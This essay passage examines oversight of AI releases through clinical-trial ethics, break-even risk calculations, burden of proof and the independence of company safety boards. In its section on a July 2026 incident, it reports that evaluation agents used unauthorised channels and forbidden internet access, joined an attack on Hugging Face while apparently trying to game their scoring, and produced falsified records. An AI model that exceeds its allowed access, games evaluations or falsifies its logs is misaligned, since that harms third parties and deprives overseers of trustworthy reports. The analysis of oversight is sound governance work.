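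A step can also become harder to reverse after the company has taken it. If thieves steal a hosted model's weights, the developer loses control of them just as if it had published them, so a board should see evidence of good security before a dangerous model enters even internal use. Dependence builds more slowly. A company might be able to withdraw a chatbot with little harm in its first week, but a year later hospitals and lonely people may rely on it. The board could require a tested fallback before safety-critical customers adopt the system, and a plan for helping attached users before the company markets it as a companion.

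## Whether it is ethical to continue while harm is uncertain

A board can't audit 3,000 conversations with a new model until people have had them. If the model is dangerous, it will harm some of those people while the board collects evidence. Clinical trials raise the same problem. Researchers usually justify continuing a trial by equipoise, or honest uncertainty about which treatment is better, though they have argued for 50 years about whose uncertainty counts.

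### One doctor's doubt or a profession's

The legal scholar Charles Fried brought the term into research ethics in 1974, in a book since reissued as *Medical experimentation* (2016). Fried held that a doctor owes each patient complete loyalty, and so may assign treatment at random only if the doctor personally judges the options equally good for that patient.

In *Equipoise*, London (2020) argues that requiring doctors to favor neither treatment is intuitive but unworkable. Doctors nearly always lean one way, so a trial could rarely start, and one that did would have to stop at the first sign of a difference. The trials that were easiest to justify would also be the least useful, because they would compare treatments that doctors already had good reason to think equal.

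In *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, Freedman (1987) pointed out that every pair of patients contributes equally to a trial's final result, so a doctor who worries about enrolling the last pair should have worried after the first. Freedman argued that hiding the results from doctors and showing them only to a monitoring committee does not help, because a doctor who agrees not to see them is like one who never phones the laboratory for a patient's test results.

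Freedman's solution was to rely on uncertainty within the profession, which he called "clinical equipoise". It exists when expert clinicians honestly disagree about which treatment is better. A doctor who firmly prefers treatment B can still enrol patients as long as responsible colleagues prefer A. Freedman also required that a successful trial be likely to settle the dispute.

A monitoring committee can therefore continue a trial in which B is ahead, provided the results are still too weak to change experts' minds. Equipoise ends when the committee believes no open-minded clinician who saw the results would still favour A. That can happen long before the planned end of the trial.

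Some committees have a similar test in their rules. *The REstart or STop Antithrombotics Randomised Trial (RESTART)* is the protocol for a trial of whether patients should resume anti-clotting drugs after a stroke caused by bleeding in the brain. The trial's monitors look for "proof beyond reasonable doubt" that the treatment is clearly right or wrong for at least some patients. They also need evidence likely to change how doctors treat future patients.

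Because of that second requirement, a trial can continue after the committee has made up its mind. In *You have to keep your nerve on a DMC*, a study based on interviews with committee members, one member recalls a large trial of streptokinase, a clot-dissolving drug, for heart attacks. Critics called the trial unethical because earlier trials had already given the answer. The member agreed that the answer was known, but thought it was right to run a trial big enough to convince everyone because "nobody had changed their clinical practice".

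This argument is much weaker for a hosted chatbot. The results of a drug trial have to persuade thousands of doctors, whereas a chatbot's monitoring board has to persuade only one company, or nobody if it can order the halt itself. Once the board is convinced that a new version is harmful, it has little reason to keep exposing people to it in order to convince others.

### Avoiding exploitation instead

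Miller and Brody (2007), in *Clinical Equipoise and the Incoherence of Research Ethics*, argue that equipoise conflates two requirements. Everyone accepts that a trial must address an unanswered question, but it does not follow that no participant should receive a treatment experts know to be inferior. For example, researchers may not know whether a new antidepressant works better than a placebo, although they know that several older drugs do. Comparing the new drug with a placebo would answer a real question, but it would violate equipoise because some patients would go without an effective treatment.

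Miller and Brody trace the mistake to treating researchers as if they were the participants' own doctors. In many trials, researchers assign treatments at random and avoid finding out which pill a participant is taking, which no good doctor would do with a patient. Trials also include biopsies and lumbar punctures that carry some risk and don't benefit the patient. Research exposes some people to risk for the benefit of others, and they want research ethics to be explicit about this and set limits on it.

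Heynemann, Lipworth and colleagues (2026) summarise those limits as two rules in *Uncertainty and novel clinical trial designs in oncology*. Whatever the value of the research, researchers must not expose participants to excessive risk, and participants must understand that they have volunteered for an experiment, not for personal medical care.

Heynemann and colleagues would keep equipoise for ordinary trials of two treatments and add other tests where it is hard to apply, such as in "immortal" trials, which can keep adding new treatments for years. Someone may have to confirm equipoise again each time a treatment is added, and it is unclear who should do it. A monitoring board would have the same problem with every major update to a model.

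London defends a version of equipoise that does not depend on a doctor's duties, so it could also apply to experiments by economists or psychologists. If a study affects people's health or their basic ability to run their own lives, each participant may be given only options that at least a reasonable minority of experts would recommend for that person. Participants may also accept some extra risk for the good of others, up to roughly the level that society allows for volunteer firefighters and lifeguards.

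### Why equipoise fits an AI release badly

Equipoise in a trial involves two treatments for the same patient, each of which some competent doctors would choose. Experts disagree about AI too, but if half think a system could cause a catastrophe and half think it is harmless, their disagreement does not make the system a reasonable choice for the people exposed to it.

A general chatbot also has many kinds of users. Experts might disagree about whether a new version is better overall but agree that its flattery makes it worse for someone with delusions. By London's test, the company should then keep that person on the old version, no matter how good the new version's average results look.

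Many rollouts would also fail Freedman's second condition, because a release without a holdout group is unlikely to settle a dispute about slow or indirect harm. The company would be exposing people to the risk with little chance of learning whether the harm is real. Almost four years after ChatGPT's launch, for example, economists still disagreed about whether AI had hurt graduates' job prospects.

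Chatbot users have not enrolled in an experiment, and those who accept the terms of service may not know that they are in one. In *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, an essay in the magazine Issues in Science and Technology, Linnet Taylor describes how software companies keep products in "continual beta" and watch in real time how people use them. Taylor considers generative AI an extreme case, and objects that regulation often makes individuals responsible for their own safety when they are the subjects of the experiment.

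Clearer notices would help users but not people who never open the product. In *LLMs beyond the lab*, Mollen (2025) asks how anyone could opt out of a system that their employer or a government office is testing. If the testers cannot tell whom the system has harmed, they cannot compensate those people.

The people who gain may also differ from the people who lose, as in the earlier example of translators competing for clients. In a drug trial, the participants usually at least have the disease the research is meant to treat.

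Mollen notes that the EU's AI Act already requires anyone testing a high-risk system in real conditions outside a regulatory sandbox (a test programme that a regulator supervises) to obtain informed consent, protect vulnerable people and register a plan. An ordinary chatbot update would usually fall outside these rules.

### Society as the test site

The main alternative to equipoise is a framework that the philosopher Ibo van de Poel set out in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015). It starts from a dilemma that David Collingridge described. People can still change a technology while it is new, but by the time they know its effects, they may depend on it too much to change it.

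Better forecasting helps only up to a point, so van de Poel proposes treating the introduction of a new technology as an experiment on society and running it responsibly, by starting small, watching closely and being ready to stop. To set the conditions for a responsible experiment, van de Poel compared three codes for research on people (the Nuremberg Code, the Declaration of Helsinki and the US Common Rule) and adapted their requirements to technology.

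Van de Poel's biggest change is to replace individual consent with approval by a democratically legitimate body. Nobody can identify everyone a new technology might affect, and if all of them had to agree, one person could block something that helped millions. The information needed for informed consent may also not exist yet. Because a majority might sacrifice a minority, other conditions give people a say, the ability to withdraw and a fair share of the benefits.

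The table applies all 16 conditions to the invented rollout under the illustrative charter.

| Condition | The chatbot rollout |
|---|---|
| 1. No other reasonable way to learn about the risks and benefits | Not ensured: the charter doesn't require a trial on copies of real requests first |
| 2. Monitoring that respects privacy | Partly met: reviewers grade conversations, but the charter has no privacy rules |
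| 3. Ability and willingness to adapt or stop | Mostly met: the board can halt expansion but not order a rollback |
| 4. Containment of risks as far as reasonably possible | Partly met: few people get the new version at first, but they could use it to harm anyone |
| 5. Deliberate, gradual scaling up | Met: 1%, then 10%, then everyone |
| 6. Flexibility, with no lock-in | Partly met: the old version stays available during the first two stages |
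| 7. No damage to society's resilience | Not covered: a hospital could come to depend on the chatbot and have no fallback |
| 8. Reasonable expectation of social benefit | Not covered: the company never has to say what the benefit is |
| 9. Clear responsibilities | Met: the charter names who can halt, override and appeal |
| 10. Informed subjects | Not covered |
| 11. Approval by a democratically legitimate body | Not met: the company and the board agree the terms between themselves |
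| 12. Subjects' influence over the experiment | Not covered |
| 13. Subjects' ability to withdraw | Not covered: users could be offered the old version, but non-users have nothing to leave |
| 14. Protection or particular benefit for vulnerable people, or their exclusion | Partly met: the board measures dangerous answers to at-risk users, who still get the new version |
| 15. Fair distribution of hazards and benefits | Not covered |
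| 16. Reversal of harm, or compensation | Not covered |

The charter handles monitoring and pausing fairly well but consent and fairness badly, as one might expect of a contract between a company and an unelected board. The company could easily fill some of the gaps by telling users about the comparison, giving them a button to return to the old version and paying into a compensation fund. Democratic approval is harder to obtain, but a legislature could set general terms for large rollouts without voting on each update.

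*Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems* says that for a new technology to count as a real experiment, it should be possible in principle to stop it. A company that publishes a model's weights can no longer stop the model's use, so the release fails van de Poel's third condition, which requires that stopping be possible.

Van de Poel presents the conditions as obligations that stronger reasons can override, so a board has to decide what to do when they conflict. For example, keeping people at risk of suicide out of the 1% stage would protect them, but the board would then learn nothing about how the new version responds to them until many more people had it.

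Critics also question the comparison with an experiment. *Editors’ Overview*, the introduction to a collection of papers on the subject, reports Kroes's argument that "control" loses its usual scientific meaning when applied to a system of people and technology. Mollen doubts that early warnings will lead to repairs. Engineers can redesign a toaster after an accident, but they can't easily remove a single fault from a language model, and an organisation that only pays for access can't change the model at all. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o suggests that a developer can at least return to an earlier version.

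### A break-even calculation

Van de Poel avoids weighing risks against benefits because that requires fairly accurate figures, which a new technology usually lacks. An invented example shows what such figures could tell a board if it had them. Suppose that continuing a rollout brings a benefit of 1 if the system is safe and a loss of 9 if it is harmful, while stopping brings neither. If *p* is the chance that the system is harmful, continuing pays on average only if:

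(1 − *p*) × 1 > *p* × 9, which means *p* < 1 ÷ (1 + 9) = 10%

Suppose continuing a rollout would bring a gain of 1 if it is harmless and a loss of 9 if it is harmful. Continuing is then worthwhile on average only if the chance of harm is below 1 ÷ (1 + 9) = 10%. If a reliable halt would cut the loss to 3, the limit rises to 1 ÷ (1 + 3) = 25%. A board that put the chance of harm at 20% should therefore continue if it could count on halting the rollout later, and otherwise stop now.

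Monitoring can fail to trigger a halt even when harm is real. Under the illustrative charter, it had about a 50% chance of detecting a 50% rise in dangerous answers at the first review, and about an 85% chance of detecting it by the second.

| Chance that the halt works | Average loss if the system is harmful | Continue if the chance of harm is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9 | 10% |
| 50% | 6 | 14% |
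| 85% | 3.9 | 20% |
| 100% | 3 | 25% |

The calculation stops being a useful guide when the loss is permanent or enormous. A halt cannot reduce a loss that has already become permanent, so the ability to halt no longer justifies accepting a higher chance of harm. If the loss were a million instead of 9, the chance of harm would have to be below about one in a million to justify continuing. Even if the board could test for the disaster safely, it would need about 3 million independent tests without a failure to be 95% confident that the chance was that low.

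Small risks also add up. Suppose that each release has a 1% chance of causing a permanent disaster, and that the board considers this loss 50 times as large as the benefit of a successful release. The board would approve every release, because 1% is below the break-even limit of about 2%. After fifty releases, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 39% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Unlike a repairable mistake, a permanent disaster may leave the company no chance to make up for it with later successes.

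The calculation also ignores consent, because it adds up everyone's gains and losses as if they belonged to one person. If users get the benefit of 1 and people who never used the product suffer the loss of 3, the limit is still 25%, whether or not those people consented to the risk. Miller and Brody's limits on exploitation and van de Poel's conditions on approval and fairness would rule out some rollouts that pass the break-even test.

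### People a halt would hurt

Stopping a deployment can also harm people. Suppose a halt keeps a new version of a chatbot from 20 million people, who together have 30,000 conversations with the chatbot about suicide each week. If the old version gives dangerous answers in 1% of those conversations and the new one in 0.5%, a mistaken halt leads to 150 more dangerous answers every week.

Trial monitors face a similar conflict. According to *Stopping randomized trials early for benefit*, they owe participants an effective treatment as soon as it is clear that one exists, but they also owe future patients accurate data. *Ethical issues in stopping randomized trials early because of apparent benefit* warns that trials stopped early for benefit systematically overestimate how well the treatment works. A run of good luck makes a treatment look better than it is and makes an early stop more likely.

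Bad luck can exaggerate harm in the same way. Suppose a new version under the charter is really 50% more dangerous than the old one. In the cases where the board halts it at the first review, it will look about 70% more dangerous on average. A regulator who based a permanent rule on that figure would be too strict. The board should therefore keep measuring after a halt, for instance by running the halted version on copies of real requests.

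The break-even calculation already counts the people who would miss out during a halt, because it includes the benefit lost by stopping, which is set at 1. Their interests are a good reason to estimate that benefit carefully, but not to assume that a rollout should continue. Someone waiting for a better chatbot still has the old one, whereas a fraud victim may never have chosen to use either version. That difference matters much less if the better version would have saved the waiting person's life.

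### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is inconclusive, the decision depends on who has to prove their case. In the RESTART trial, the monitors needed strong proof before they would advise a change. The illustrative charter also puts the burden of proof on the board until there is a halt.

The charter could instead require the company to show, at the first review, that the new version is less than 50% more dangerous than the old one. The table compares the two rules, using the same 5,000 graded conversations per version and allowing the company's proof a 5% chance of error.

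| The new version is really | Chance of continuing if the board must prove harm | Chance of continuing if the company must prove safety |
|---|---|---|
| As safe as the old one | About 99% | Just over 60% |
| 50% more dangerous | About 50% | About 5% |

Putting the burden of proof on the company would stop most dangerous versions but also delay nearly 40% of safe ones. If reviewers graded twice as many conversations, a safe version's chance of passing would rise to nearly 90%, so the company would have a reason to pay for better evidence. Under the charter's rule, more evidence mainly makes a halt more likely, so the company has much less reason to want it.

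*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) finds that several proposals to put the burden on developers share the same reasoning: developers know more about their models than regulators do, so they should bear the risk of failing to show that they comply. The paper also identifies mathematically which rules regulators could enforce this way and which they could not.

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* points to nuclear power, where a US reactor design must show that large-scale core meltdowns would be expected less than once in 10,000 years. AI has no agreed figure like this. The paper also concedes that a watertight safety case for a very advanced model may be impossible before the model has been trained. If so, a developer that strictly required such a case before training could never train the model.

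Kapoor and Narayanan would put more of the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict a system. Their position is strongest for general-purpose products, because nobody can prove that a chatbot is harmless in every use. But a developer could show that a new version is no worse than the last one on a short list of serious harms.

Who decides which risks must be addressed matters as much as who has the burden of proof. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) objects that developers now choose which risks to consider, set the thresholds and judge whether their own safeguards are good enough. In effect, they decide which risks society should tolerate. Requiring developers to prove safety would achieve little if they could also set the standard for it.

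The burden of proof could reasonably depend on who bears the risk and whether the harm is reversible. The board should have to show that a harm exists if it is repairable and falls on users who know about the test and can leave. The company should have to show that the risk is acceptably low if the harm would be permanent or would fall on people who never agreed to it. For example, a change to the chatbot's writing style could go ahead unless the board found a problem, but a version that could imitate a customer's relatives on the phone would have to wait until the company provided its evidence.

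## Whether a board can stay independent under commercial pressure

A company that gives a board the power to halt its product will probably also choose the board's members, pay them and supply their evidence. Drug companies have a similar relationship with the committees that monitor their trials. But committee members' careers usually do not depend on the drug, and the FDA can stop the trial if the company ignores bad news. A board overseeing an AI release may have neither protection, and the company could lose customers to a rival during a halt.

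A board's ability to withstand commercial pressure depends largely on six things. Someone other than the product's managers should appoint the members, and their pay should not depend on the product's success. Members need protection from dismissal after an unwelcome decision. They also need their own staff, because a few part-time members can't read millions of logs, and the staff need to take data directly from the company's systems. Finally, a company that overrules the board should face a consequence, such as having to publish its reasons or notify a regulator.

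### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee began in 2024 as an advisory group that included chief executive Sam Altman. That September, according to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), it became an independent committee with the authority to delay a release. Its chair is Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University.

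The committee's powers gained legal backing in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation kept control. California's attorney general agreed not to object, on conditions set out in a *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The committee belongs to the nonprofit, and a contract must give it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. It can halt a release even when the model's risks fall within OpenAI's own thresholds. The memorandum contains no criteria for when to halt one.

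When deciding safety and security issues, the committee and the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests, so a director can't oppose a halt on the grounds that it would reduce profits. But the director could still argue that the product's benefits outweigh its risks, or that a halt would let a less careful company take the lead. Both arguments are about the mission, and acting on either would also protect the company's revenue.

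Unlike most of the other directors, Kolter sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the company's. He can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and must receive the safety information that its directors receive. This prevents the directors from withholding that information from him, but it does not help if managers have not given it to the directors.

O'Brien (2025) reported in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* that Kolter would not say whether the committee had ever held up a release. In May 2026, Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more information had delayed other models. He also testified that the company had not pushed back.

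Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of the restructuring, found this encouraging but noted that details were missing. Without knowing which models the committee delayed, for how long and why, outsiders can't tell whether it stopped something dangerous or asked for a few extra days of testing. It is also unclear whether the committee had any part in OpenAI's decision to drop GPT-6.1 Astra.

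The committee does unevenly on the six tests:

| Test | OpenAI's committee |
|---|---|
| Appointment | Members are directors of the nonprofit, and nearly all of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board |
| Pay and business ties | The memorandum has no rule on members' pay. One of the four members named in 2024 runs Quora, a major OpenAI customer |
| Dismissal | The memorandum sets no fixed terms. OpenAI must warn the attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority, but not before changing its members |
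| Staff | The company must lend the nonprofit the staff it reasonably needs, but there was no public sign of dedicated oversight staff by September 2026 |
| Data | The company's leaders brief the committee, which also has regular contact with the safety teams |
| Being overruled | A California court can settle disputes over the memorandum, but OpenAI has no stated duty to publish an override |

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain counted ten directors of OpenAI's nonprofit, nine of whom were also directors of the company. Six of the ten had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Two directors who joined in July run the banks Nubank and BNY, both OpenAI customers. This gives them a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, but a bank could also lose a great deal from an unsafe model, so they would not automatically favour a release. The company's own board decides whether a director's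 outside interests compromise their independence.

The shortage of staff should be easier to fix. If the company and the nonprofit disagree about what support the nonprofit needs, the memorandum lets the nonprofit's board decide. The board could therefore demand a team for the committee now, though nearly everyone voting on the demand would also be a director of the company that has to meet it. Employees borrowed from OpenAI would still depend on it for their careers, so the committee would also need some staff of its own.

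Not For Private Gain also objected that OpenAI had not explained what counts as a "safety and security" decision or published the contract that gives the committee its approval right. The memorandum mentions halting releases and gives the committee oversight of model development, but it leaves unclear whether the committee could stop a training run or an internal test.

Christiano's arrival on the nonprofit's board and the committee is one important change since that critique. He has publicly criticised the whole industry's progress on safety, including OpenAI's. The memorandum set a deadline of late October 2026 for having a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board. Christiano mentioned only that board, which suggests he could fill the role but does not confirm it. Even if he does, and the other ten directors remain, nine of the eleven will still serve on both boards.

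### What the July 2026 incident tested

The break-in at Hugging Face tested whether a warning inside OpenAI could reach someone who would act on it. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The entries for June 27 and July 7 come from Not For Private Gain.

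| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | Staff linked suspicious activity to an evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required" |
| July 5 | After an internal service failed, the security team opened an incident. The leaders of the response did not know about the message board |
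| July 7 | OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity evaluations after repairs |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems |
| July 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19 | A security alert led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the evaluations |
| July 20 | OpenAI found that its own agents were responsible, and told the public the next day |

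Nearly eight weeks passed between the first sighting and the first stopped evaluation. On the public evidence, the main failure was that the people with the authority to stop the work didn't have the facts, and some of those who did have them didn't recognise their importance. A more independent committee would have done no better if it had relied on the same briefings.

Direct access to data could have helped. OpenAI already had software that monitored its models' reasoning, but had not used it on these evaluations. OpenAI estimated that the current version of the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Even without reading logs, a board's staff could have asked for a list of the tests that ran without monitoring.

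Little is known about what the committee did. OpenAI announced in July that the committee would oversee the investigation, but did not mention it in the August account. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier failures. *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents by September 11. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. The committee could reasonably ask for the power to approve restarts after a serious incident.

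OpenAI also invited outside investigators. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation would score them. About 7% of the agent records the investigators evaluated contained small falsifications, so a board can't assume a company's logs are accurate, even if the company has handed over everything it has.

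The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and received about 1,300 agent records. They had planned to stay for two days, but OpenAI invited them back after they pointed out gaps in the data. However, OpenAI chose the period they could examine, June 26 to July 13, and could remove non-public information from their report. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were outside the scope, so METR could not judge whether managers or the committee should have acted sooner.

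METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also acknowledged that it needs good relations with AI companies, and worried that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting outsiders after future incidents. These concerns affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, although it stands by its conclusions. A monitoring board with a right to enter would risk less by being blunt, because it would not need to be invited back.

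California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the incident in November. The state claimed that OpenAI had acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but disclosed only 27 publicly (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). It also alleged that OpenAI had answered subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026). An OpenAI spokesperson said the state seemed to be singling out the company over a problem every major AI laboratory had found (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

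The court has not yet tested these allegations. The state sued the nonprofit as well as the company, which puts the committee in an awkward position. The committee has a duty to find and correct failures at the company, but the nonprofit's lawyers may prefer that its directors write as little as possible about those failures.

The committee also needs employees who will tell it what managers leave out. In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote to the committee. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they warned that their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts. One of the three had been METR's technical contact during the investigation. They believed they had acted within the company's norms and denied being the source of a press leak. The letter gives only their side,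 but the committee can investigate the effect on other staff without first deciding whether the dismissals were fair. It could interview safety staff privately and protect them from retaliation for what they disclose.

The researchers also asked OpenAI to keep its promise to place outside assessors in the company. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot that began in November as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised.

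### Anthropic's trust and the dismissal of Sam Altman

Anthropic tries to protect its mission by giving a trust the power to appoint directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it announced in 2023, can appoint a growing number of them, eventually a majority. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. Christiano was one of the first trustees.

Appointments are more independent under this arrangement than on OpenAI's committee, because the people choosing directors do not also sit on the company's board. But the trust's main power, replacing directors, works slowly. It could change how a company handles its next few releases, whereas a faulty chatbot update can reach everyone in a day. The trustees' independence is also limited, because a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The required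 majority is meant to be high, but investors could still reach it if the trust became very costly to them.

OpenAI's crisis in 2023 showed that a board's formal power can fail under commercial pressure. On November 17, the nonprofit's board dismissed its CEO, Sam Altman, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board had the legal right to do so, and investors had no vote. But Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them also expected to sell shares soon at a high price. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats.

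The board had also lacked information it needed to monitor a rollout. Public Citizen's *California’s Attorney General Must Investigate OpenAI’s Non-Profit Status and Valuation* complained that the board had not known in advance about a release of ChatGPT.

The crisis is an imperfect precedent for a safety halt. A law firm that later reviewed the dismissal concluded that product safety concerns had not caused it. Halting one product for two weeks is also a much smaller demand on employees than losing their chief executive. The board would have had a stronger case if it could have cited a written rule and published the evidence that triggered it.

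Employees may also support a halt. Korbak and colleagues mention that 394 OpenAI employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition whose title suggests concern about the speed of development. Such employees might support a board that explained its reasons to them.

### Why a company loses ground by halting alone

Even a completely independent board has to consider what rivals will do. Suppose that two companies each have a new model of doubtful safety. If both wait, each earns 4 from its current model. If only one launches, it earns 8 and the other earns 2. If both launch, each earns 5. Every launch also leads to accidents that cost each company 2 in lost trust and stricter rules, whichever company caused them. The resulting profits, all invented, are:

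| | The rival waits | The rival launches |
|---|---|---|
| The company waits | Company 4, rival 4 | Company 0, rival 6 |
| The company launches | Company 6, rival 0 | Company 1, rival 1 |

The company earns more by launching whatever the rival does. It earns 6 instead of 4 if the rival waits, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival launches. The rival faces the same choice, so both launch and earn 1 each, although they would have earned 4 each if both had waited. A penalty of 3 for launching would make waiting the better choice whatever the rival does. The company would then earn 3 instead of 4 by launching if the rival waited, and would lose 2 instead of earning 0 if the rival launched.

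A board that must ignore profits can still refuse to approve a launch. But if customers move to a rival's model with the same fault, the halt protects fewer people than the board expected. The company may also lose influence over how others build AI, and money it would have spent on safety. A board can reasonably consider these effects, but a company that wants to avoid a halt will bring them up every time.

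How much a company loses by halting alone depends on what it halts. Under the illustrative charter, everyone keeps the old chatbot during a halt, so a delay of a few weeks would probably drive away few customers. Stopping a major training run for six months is much more serious if rivals are only a few months behind, because they could build the next model first.

### Proposals for shared limits

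On November 30, 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman, another OpenAI founder, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safeguards and human abilities improved, and companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each one. Altman and Brockman still defended competition, which they credited with driving progress and preventing a concentration of power.

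The Next Web reported that the suggested yardstick, from OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, was perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the three words that actually come next probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so under a limit, a model's perplexity could not fall below a set level until the company had shown that its safeguards were good enough.

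Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit on perplexity would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at completing tasks without making it better at predicting text. A company that had reached the limit could therefore keep making its models more capable. This would be bad, because OpenAI found that reinforcement learning had strengthened the kind of cheating that may have contributed to the July incident.

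Perplexity is a surrogate endpoint, and Kaplan's objections are the usual ones to surrogates. They are good reasons to combine perplexity with tests of capabilities such as hacking or automating research, but not to reject a shared limit. Anthropic's willingness to publish its figures is useful whatever the companies decide to measure, because an agreement can't work unless they can compare their models.

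On the day OpenAI made its proposal, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to improve security and alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. A company can therefore slow down a little without waiting for an agreement, but small delays add up. If the 14-day wait held back four successive models in a year, Anthropic would lose eight weeks, a large part of a lead of only a few months.

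A shared limit on capability would not help a board that wanted to halt a chatbot for flattering its users or giving dangerous medical advice, because the model might be well below the limit. For faults like these, companies could agree that when one company's board halts a product, the other companies will test their own products for the same fault within days and publish the results. The company that halted first would then be less likely to lose customers to a rival with the same fault. Companies would need to carefully design any agreement to delay products, because competition law restricts deals between rivals.

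### Which remedy addresses which problem

The remedies solve different problems:

| Remedy | Appointment | Information | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| More directors who sit only on the nonprofit's board | Helps, but two of eleven is still few | Little effect | No effect |
| Fixed terms and pay from a shared industry fund | Helps | No effect | No effect |
| The board's own staff, with direct access to logs | No effect | Helps most | No effect |
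| Outside assessors inside the company | Little effect if the company selects them | Helps, within the scope the company allows | No effect |
| A duty to publish delay requests and overrides | Helps outsiders see whether members are independent | Helps the public more than the board | No effect |
| A ban on considering shareholders' interests | No effect | No effect | Removes one reason to give way, but not the argument about less careful rivals |
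| Shared limits | No effect | Helps if every company reports the same measurements | Helps if the main rivals join and someone enforces the limits |
| A law that covers every developer | Can set rules for choosing members | Can compel disclosure | Helps most, within the country's reach |

OpenAI should first improve the information the committee receives. The July incident exposed the lack of information more clearly than any other weakness, and the memorandum already lets the nonprofit's board insist on more support. A few full-time investigators with access to the company's systems would cost OpenAI very little compared with a delayed training run. They would also make the next appointment to the committee more valuable, because even a well-qualified member such as Christiano can't assess evidence the committee doesn't receive.

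Changing who appoints the members matters most when the evidence is clear and the company still wants to continue. A director with a commercial tie may then find it easier to ask for one more test than to vote for a halt. OpenAI could reduce this risk by filling the committee with people who sit only on the nonprofit's board, have no business with the company, and serve fixed terms.

None of this would stop a rival from launching. A well-informed, independent board could probably delay a chatbot update for a few weeks on its own, but it would struggle to pause a company's largest training run for six months while others continued. A pause that long would need an agreement with the main rivals or a law that applied to all of them.
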